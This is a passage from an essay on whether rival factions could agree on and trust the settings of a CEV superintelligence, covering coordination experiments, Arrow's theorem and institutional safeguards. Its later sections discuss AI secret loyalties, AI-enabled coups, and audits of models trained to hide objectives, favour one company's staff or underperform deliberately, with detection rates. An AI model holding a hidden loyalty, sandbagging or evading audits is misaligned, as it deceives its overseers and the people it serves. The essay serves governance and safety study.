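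Real factions are closest to the players who knew only their own values, because they have a good idea of what they want but a poorer idea of what everyone else wants. Hiding the result from them would probably not be enough to make them settle on the obvious option.

One experiment supports equal treatment. Isoni and colleagues describe a game with three possible matches, which paid the two players 10 and 9, 9 and 10, or 9 and 9. The third match had the lowest total, yet 69% of people chose it. When it paid 9 and 8 instead, only 5.6% did. Players could therefore settle on an equal outcome even though each could have done better, but they had to see that it was equal. Factions that do not know what CEV will produce can see only that the weights are equal, not whether the outcome will be.

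These games probably make agreement look harder than it would be, because the players, unlike governments, could not talk to each other. Isoni and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with open bargaining, people tended to agree on deals that gave both sides equal earnings. But most of the games had only two players. If eight governments each had an independent 90% chance of proposing equal weights, all eight would propose them 43% of the time. If the chance were 60%, that would happen less than 2% of the time, and they would usually have to negotiate.

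An obvious option can also be unfair. Players in other experiments coordinated using each other's gender, or favoured whoever the instructions described as moving first. In a race to build AI, the leading team might become the obvious one to obey.

### What fairness leaves to the designers

Arbital argues that some choices are less selfish than others, even if a sceptic would call the search for neutrality hopeless. The sceptic it imagines says that whoever chooses how to combine people's wishes is deciding what the AI will do, and that talk of higher justice only disguises this. A builder who gives everyone a volcano lair because he likes volcano lairs is not being selfish, but he is ignoring everyone who doesn't want one. Asking people what they want is better, even though the builder has to decide how to ask.

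Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, made the sceptic's point more carefully in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argued that society has no single combined moral view for an AI to discover, because the answer depends on three decisions:

- Standing is the decision about whose views count.
- Measurement is the decision about how to find out what those views are.
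- Aggregation is the decision about how to combine them.

Designers must set standing, measurement and aggregation before the AI starts, because it would need some version of all three to make those choices itself. Measurement has large effects, though it can look like a technical matter. Many people say they care about the suffering of farm animals and eat them anyway, so a program that went by what people say could treat animals quite differently from one that went by what they do.

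Baum is right that somebody has to decide, but that alone does not show that every decision favours a faction. Every country has to choose a side of the road to drive on, and hardly anyone would fight over which side. His argument has force here because factions can foresee some of the effects of choices about standing, measurement and aggregation. He also points out that other approaches to AI ethics face similar decisions. For example, a builder who ignores public opinion and programs in his favourite moral theory still has to decide whether it protects future generations.

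Aggregation raises a problem even with two people. Suppose Ann wants a religious future, Ben wants a secular one, and a rule has to pick one of the two. The rule should treat both people alike and both futures alike, but no rule can do both. If it picks the religious future, it should still pick that one after Ann and Ben exchange wishes, because it doesn't matter who wants what. But the exchange also gives each future the supporter the other had, so a rule that treats the futures alike should now pick the secular one.

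An AI facing a tie can divide the future, toss a coin or leave things as they are. Arbital similarly suggests that a helper who can bring only one juice to two people who want different ones should look for a juice they both like, and otherwise flip a coin. An exact tie among eight billion people is very unlikely, but two large blocs could be close enough that the winner depends on a disputed detail of the weighting.

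### What Arrow's theorem shows

People often cite Arrow's theorem as proof that nobody can combine wishes fairly. Kenneth Arrow, an economist, considered rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and produce a ranking for the whole group. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

1. It gives a complete and consistent ranking whatever rankings people hold.
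2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
3. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
4. No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Majority voting breaks the first condition because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as happened with the three groups of delegates in the parliament. Giving points for first, second and third place avoids such cycles but breaks the third condition, because adding another option can change which of two existing options ranks higher.

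The theorem does not show that every rule favours some faction. Scoring options by their place in each person's ranking treats all people alike and all options alike, so it is neutral in procedure. But whoever draws up the list of options can influence the winner, so factions would have a reason to fight for control of the list.

The theorem does not apply directly to CEV either, because CEV also considers how strongly people hold their wishes. A program that adds up strengths on a common scale can meet a suitably restated version of Arrow's conditions. But Amartya Sen later proved that knowing the strength of each person's wishes does not help unless the program can also compare strengths between people. Comparing them requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can decide who wins, as in the example with shrines and cities.

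CEV could also avoid Arrow's impossibility result by giving up a complete ranking of plans. If the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, it never has to rank the plans they disagree about, and Arrow's conditions no longer conflict. The builders then need a rule for what the AI does where people disagree, and leaving things as they are is not neutral either.

### Fair treatment of people who lose

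Iason Gabriel, one of the researchers behind the harvesting experiments, has since developed an account of fairness that does not require equal effects. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he and Geoff Keeling argue that designers should be able to justify what an AI does to the people it affects, including people with very different beliefs about what is valuable. They want developers to align AI with principles produced by a fair process. They think following the user's intentions, or being helpful, honest and harmless, is not enough, because these standards give too little guidance when people have competing claims and do not explain why those people should accept the outcome.

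Their account concerns AI systems in general, not CEV, but it suggests a better aim than neutral effects. Someone who loses a fair court case has done worse than his opponent but hasn't been cheated. Similarly, a religious minority might accept a mostly secular future if the program had properly considered the minority's claims and could explain the decision in terms they recognized. This might also make losing less humiliating.

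Somebody must design the fair process itself, deciding who takes part, how they state their claims and what happens if they disagree. These are Baum's three decisions again. Fairness also persuades only people who care about it, and a general who can seize the laboratory will probably first consider what he would lose by accepting the process. Even so, people can unite against him more easily if most of them accept the justification for the process.

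### Whether the program can correct its own bias

Yudkowsky says humanity can rewrite imperfect settings. But the first revision uses the original settings, so their bias might carry over into the correction. Whether the bias fades or lasts depends on how people revise the settings.

Suppose a project has to divide weight between its contributors and everyone else. The contributors, after reflection, would keep 60% for themselves, while everyone else would give them 10%. The program can revise the weights by averaging these proposals according to each side's current weight, or by adopting the proposal of whichever side has a majority.

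| First settings | Revision rule | Contributors' weight at the start | After one revision | After two | After three | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors only | Average | 100% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Everyone equally | Average | About 0% | 10% | 15% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Contributors only | Majority | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone equally | Majority | About 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

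With averaging, the starting settings don't affect the final result, so the factions would have much less reason to fight over them. With majority rule, the side that starts with a majority keeps it, so the first settings decide the result permanently. Yudkowsky dropped compromise from the first program partly because he feared it would preserve the builders' mistakes. But in this example averaging, a kind of compromise, removes the builders' bias, and letting the winners rewrite the rules preserves it. A compromise that required everyone's consent could also preserve the bias, since either side could block any loss of its weight.

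Averaging works only if both sides are willing to share. If neither would give the other anything, the weights never change. If the contributors would keep everything while everyone else went on offering them 10%, the contributors would hold 90% of the weight after 22 revisions, even if they started with none. Extrapolated people would presumably foresee this and stop being generous. A group that starts with no weight, such as animals or people not yet born, stays at zero unless somebody else chooses to give it some.

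Yudkowsky suggests that CEV might examine all the possible first programs and where each would lead, then ask what humane philosophers would think of them, in case one was clearly best. But the program doing this would itself be one of the candidates, and it would have to use its own idea of a humane philosopher, while a rival program might choose different philosophers.

Some people have suggested testing whether the starting point matters by running CEV from the values of people in an earlier century and seeing if the result moves towards modern values. If every period's values led to the same result, it would hardly matter whose values CEV started from. Some of CEV's supporters think that different results would mean either that the program is faulty or that human values are too incoherent for the project to be worth trying.

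That conclusion is too strong, because moral progress might consist partly of lasting commitments that people adopt by accident. One generation might permanently decide that death is bad, and a later one that pleasure is good, though neither decision was inevitable. A program that started with people alive today could then work well by their standards, while one that started with the ancient Greeks would miss much of what people today value. A participant in one discussion guessed that 2% to 20% of the result might depend on history in this way. That share would matter little to someone who wants a safe home and a long life, but a movement that wants the whole universe might fight for it.

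A convergence test would also need a program that could nearly run CEV already, and far better knowledge of dead people's minds than anyone has. Revealing the results would end the ignorance that makes agreement easier. The builders could have the test report only whether different starting points produce the same outcome. If they do, the factions have little left to fight over, but if they don't, every faction learns that the initial settings are worth fighting for.

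## Whether rivals can trust that the agreed settings will run

Even if the factions agreed on every setting, they would still have to trust the builders to keep their promise to use those settings, which is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* speculates that the first project to develop superintelligence might quickly automate nearly the whole economy, raise its own army, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. The project might also hand power back, for instance by giving its models to political leaders, but only if it chose to.

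In the earlier example, two hostile factions each have a 0.35 chance of winning a fight. Suppose one of them builds the AI, and the settings promise each faction half of the future. If the other faction, the outsider, expects nothing when the builder cheats, accepting is worth 0.50 times its confidence that the settings will run, so it accepts only if it is at least 70% confident. A larger share would make up for some of its doubt, but an honest builder also needs at least 0.35, so it can offer at most 0.65. With that share, the outsider must still be about 54% confident, and below that level no division of the future prevents a fight.

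Factions that could tolerate each other's rule need much less trust. In the friendlier version of the example, each valued the other's control at 0.80 and fighting at 0.63, so the outsider would accept even if it were certain the builder would cheat.

### Four ways the promise could fail

The builders might change the settings late, for example by replacing a published base of all living humans with a list of twelve names the night before launch. Better settings would reduce this risk somewhat, because outsiders can check a simple base against the program more easily than a long table of weights, and builders who already like what the settings give them have less reason to cheat. But some late edits may be honest repairs, and banning them would leave known faults in place. Restarting the inspection after every edit seems more sensible, although it would delay the launch and give rivals more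 time to catch up.

An insider might instead plant a secret loyalty, which makes an AI covertly serve some person or group while it appears to work normally. The written settings could still be exactly what everyone agreed, and the head of the project might not know about the loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, list states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents as possible culprits. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and agency to scheme for somebody across many situations, but may gain both in the near future. Fairer settings would reduce the number of people who want to plant a loyalty, but not to zero, and in a project with thousands of staff, one such person might be enough.

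The AI might also fail to follow its settings without anyone having cheated. Better settings do little to prevent this, except that simpler ones leave less to get wrong. A malfunction would harm the builders too, so it gives a rival a reason to stop the project but not to capture it, unless the rival thinks its own engineers are more competent. Outsiders may also struggle to tell a malfunction from fraud. A good future can look wrong even to a tolerant Last Judge, so a builder who had cheated could claim that humanity had changed its mind on reflection.

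Finally, a state might take over the project, as Hibbard predicted the US government would. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) explains why AI companies may be more exposed to takeover than arms manufacturers. American defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across politically important districts. An AI company is unlikely to employ many people for its size, voters may blame it for mass unemployment, and its profits could be enormous. Settings could reduce a government's motive by giving its leaders as much as they could get from a takeover, but that would weight people by their power, which the weak have good reason to resist.

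### Checks that people could set up early

Arbital suggests early commitments, in which Alice, Bob and Carol would agree now on what Dennis and Evelyn should do with a later AI. While nobody knows who will end up in Dennis's position, everyone has a reason to want him constrained. But Dennis and Evelyn have promised nothing, and once they control the laboratory they may see no reason to honour a bargain between other people.

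A physical check might hold rivals to the agreed settings. Bostrom mentions a switch that could remotely disable critical AI hardware if enough of several keyholders agreed. Suppose five governments hold keys and any three can stop the machines. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of misusing its key, the chance that at least one does so is 41%, but the chance that at least three do is less than 1%. If each would act against a real breach 80% of the time, at least three would act 94% of the time. The real figures would be worse because allied governments would tend to act together. The switch would also lose most of its value at launch, since a superintelligence with a reason to keep running could probably get around it. Before launch, however, the keyholders could use the switch to insist on an inspection.

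*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how an unchecked small group might use advanced AI to seize power. Past coups needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and could fail if too many refused. AI systems that can replace them would remove this obstacle. Davidson and his colleagues worry about three situations: institutions may deploy AI that openly obeys one leader, AI may have secret loyalties, and a few people may have exclusive use of the most capable systems. To prevent a coup, they recommend rules against AI helping anyone seize power, audits for secret loyalties, strong security, and access to the most powerful capabilities for several independent groups.

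A team about to launch CEV would, almost by definition, have exclusive use of the most capable system in the world. If the team shared access, other parties could use the project's own AI to look for tampering in its code. This would be useful against a late change by the builders but much less useful against a secret loyalty, because the AI doing the checking might itself have that loyalty.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four kinds of defence:

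- Developers secure the infrastructure, with strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter and programmes to detect disloyal insiders.
- They check the training data and keep records of where it came from.
- They audit the finished model, both by testing its behaviour and by examining its internal workings.
- They monitor the model in use and block harmful actions, on the assumption that an audit may have missed something.

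Banerjee and Aarne think all four are significantly underdeveloped and that market pressure alone is unlikely to improve them enough. They want the US government to help, partly by having intelligence agencies test the security of AI laboratories. This could protect an American project from foreign spies. But American intelligence's approval of an American superintelligence would not reassure China, because China would suspect the American government too. Rivals need their own inspectors, or inspectors whom neither side controls.

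### Whether outsiders could find a hidden loyalty

Researchers have begun to test how well auditors can discover what a model was trained to do. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective based on reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted. Four teams of human auditors then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. The paper also cites another audit in which investigators limited to a model's inputs and outputs could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

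Three out of four is encouraging, but the result comes from one model and four teams, and people who know the answer can't replay the game. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a larger test with an AI investigator instead of people. They chose 14 behaviours to hide in an existing language model, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour they made four versions of the model, combining two ways of implanting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, for a total of 56 models. The investigator investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

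The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. Success also depended heavily on the training method. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool added more than about two percentage points to ordinary conversation.

One of the 14 behaviours resembles what a faction might fear from a CEV project. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed the favouritism. When the investigator had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed up this clue and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of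 16 on another. The right tool can therefore matter a great deal, but the investigator ignored or misread useful evidence from some tools.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much a clean audit would reassure the hostile outsider. Suppose the outsider's only worry is that the AI has a secret loyalty. It starts out 50% confident that there is none, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If an audit that catches 58% of secret loyalties finds nothing, the outsider's confidence rises to about 70%, just enough for it to accept half of the future. If the audit catches only 22%, a clean result raises its confidence to about 56%. It would then want at least 62% of the future, close to the most that the builder could offer.

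The assumption about false alarms is generous. Every model in the test had something to hide, and the investigator always had to offer ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often it would clear an honest model. A rival looking for an excuse to attack could use a list of ten suspicions as one. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad tendencies arose more diffusely. But their investigator was a fairly small AI model, and a stronger one might find more.

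*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who saw only a model's outputs rarely detected a secret loyalty that showed in few circumstances. They did somewhat better when they knew whom the model served, and checks of the training data worked better. Rivals of a CEV project would have a short list of suspects whom the AI might secretly serve, beginning with the project's founder and its host government. An unknown insider would not be on that list, so the rivals would also want to see the training data. The builders would hesitate to show it, because data and training records reveal how to build the AI and could help a rival finish its own sooner.

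### Joint projects, shared ownership and sabotage

Because inspection alone may not be enough, people have proposed institutions that would reduce what a faction could gain by fighting or racing. These institutions affect the four doubts differently.

| Arrangement | Late changes | Secret loyalties | Malfunction | Takeover by a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint international project | Harder, because members watch one another | Possibly more likely, because more states have staff inside | Less haste if no rival project remains | Harder, except for the host |
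| Open global investment | Somewhat harder, if outside shareholders have real votes | Little effect | Slightly less haste | More costly, because powerful people own shares |
| Threatened sabotage | No inspection, but a suspected change invites attack | Little effect | Fewer projects reach the dangerous stage | Little effect on the host |

A joint project would reduce the gain from seizure most if every strong state joined. No member could hope to win a race against the others, and each would have its own engineers in the laboratory when the AI started. Bostrom's main objection is that the people who now hold power and money may have no reason to agree to such a project. He also notes that no international governance body runs a leading AI project today, that a treaty could take a long time, and that it would be hard to keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries. A government could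 still race by staying out, or it could join, learn the methods, leave, and finish first at home.

Open global investment requires less of governments. In one version, a single American company that Bostrom calls AGI Corp sells shares to people and governments worldwide, including America's rivals. A single country might own up to 20%. The US government would regulate the company but promise not to nationalize it or impose confiscatory taxes, and the company would place some of its data centres abroad to make expropriation harder. Rivals would share in the profits and vote on how the company used its technology, so they would have less reason to sabotage it. Bostrom likes the model partly because it relies on property law, which people have tested for much longer than any treaty on AI.

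The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much shareholding might help, although the model does not include it. Suppose that each of two hostile teams owned 20% of the other's project and cared only about its share of the result. A rival's success would then be worth a quarter as much to a team as its own (0.20 against 0.80), so enmity would fall from 1 to 0.75. If both teams knew everything about each other's capability, and capability and recklessness counted equally, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to about 56%. Bostrom also expects a modest effect. He thinks shareholding would certainly not persuade America's rivals to give up their projects at present, but might make the projects less urgent, and could be the deciding factor if racing became obviously dangerous.

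Bostrom's main worry about rivals is that Washington might restrict the sale of advanced AI for security reasons. China could then own a fifth of AGI Corp and still fall behind militarily. Shares could also leave outsiders with income but little control, though Bostrom would like both to be widely spread. In his example of possible share classes, an ordinary share has one vote and the most powerful kind has 1,000. If a company had 990 ordinary shares and 10 of the powerful ones, holders of 1% of the shares would have 91% of the votes.

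Shareholding is unequal between individuals too. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything, Bostrom puts world stock ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project that belonged equally to all Americans would score about 0.96, because it would exclude 95.8% of humanity. By this measure, open investment is slightly more equal than American nationalization but far less equal than CEV with the base and equal weights that Yudkowsky proposed, which would score 0.

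Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence. It does not specify what a superintelligence should want, so the shareholders might choose CEV but would not be bound to it. He thinks people with modest wishes might do well under almost any owner, since someone with 1,000 galaxies could give every living person ten solar systems by donating 0.1% of them. He doubts that this would comfort a government in a race, and thinks a visible shareholding might reassure it more.

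In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on fear of sabotage. They argue that states are already in a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that tries to gain a monopoly on advanced AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished, and a single rival that considers the danger unacceptable may be enough to disable it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this could produce a stalemate that postpones superintelligence without long treaty negotiations.

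Deterrence could greatly reduce the value of racing. If sabotage stopped nine attempts in ten, the hostile faction's 0.35 chance of winning would fall to 0.035. If the faction counts a stalemate as worth nothing, it would then prefer even a 10% share under the agreed settings. But this works only if the saboteurs spare the agreed project. If they stop it just as often, the promised share is worth 0.01 and the faction would rather race. Every state able to carry out sabotage would therefore have a veto over the settings, while countries without that ability would have no say. A state could use its veto merely because it suspected a secret loyalty.

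*Against racing to AGI* warns that large projects with government support may become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Rivals would then have to threaten missile strikes, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points to many cases of countries sabotaging a rival's military technology, but expresses considerable uncertainty about whether deterrence of this kind is likely and how stable it would be.

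### The agreements of September 2026

Companies and governments have recently taken small steps towards outside scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to let third-party evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. Evaluators who stayed until launch could notice a late change of settings, but a foreign rival would believe them only if it had helped choose them and could hear from them directly.

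On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described its terms as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord does little to solve the commitment problem, because it is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and a signatory can withdraw when withdrawing matters most.

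Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments, as Axios reported. Such a channel could carry a warning that somebody had tampered with a project, but it would not let either side inspect the other's machines.

The reported terms of these three arrangements do not cover whose values a superintelligence would serve. Only the dialogue includes a rival state, so it is the most likely place for the two governments to raise the subject. Their next exchange is due by November.
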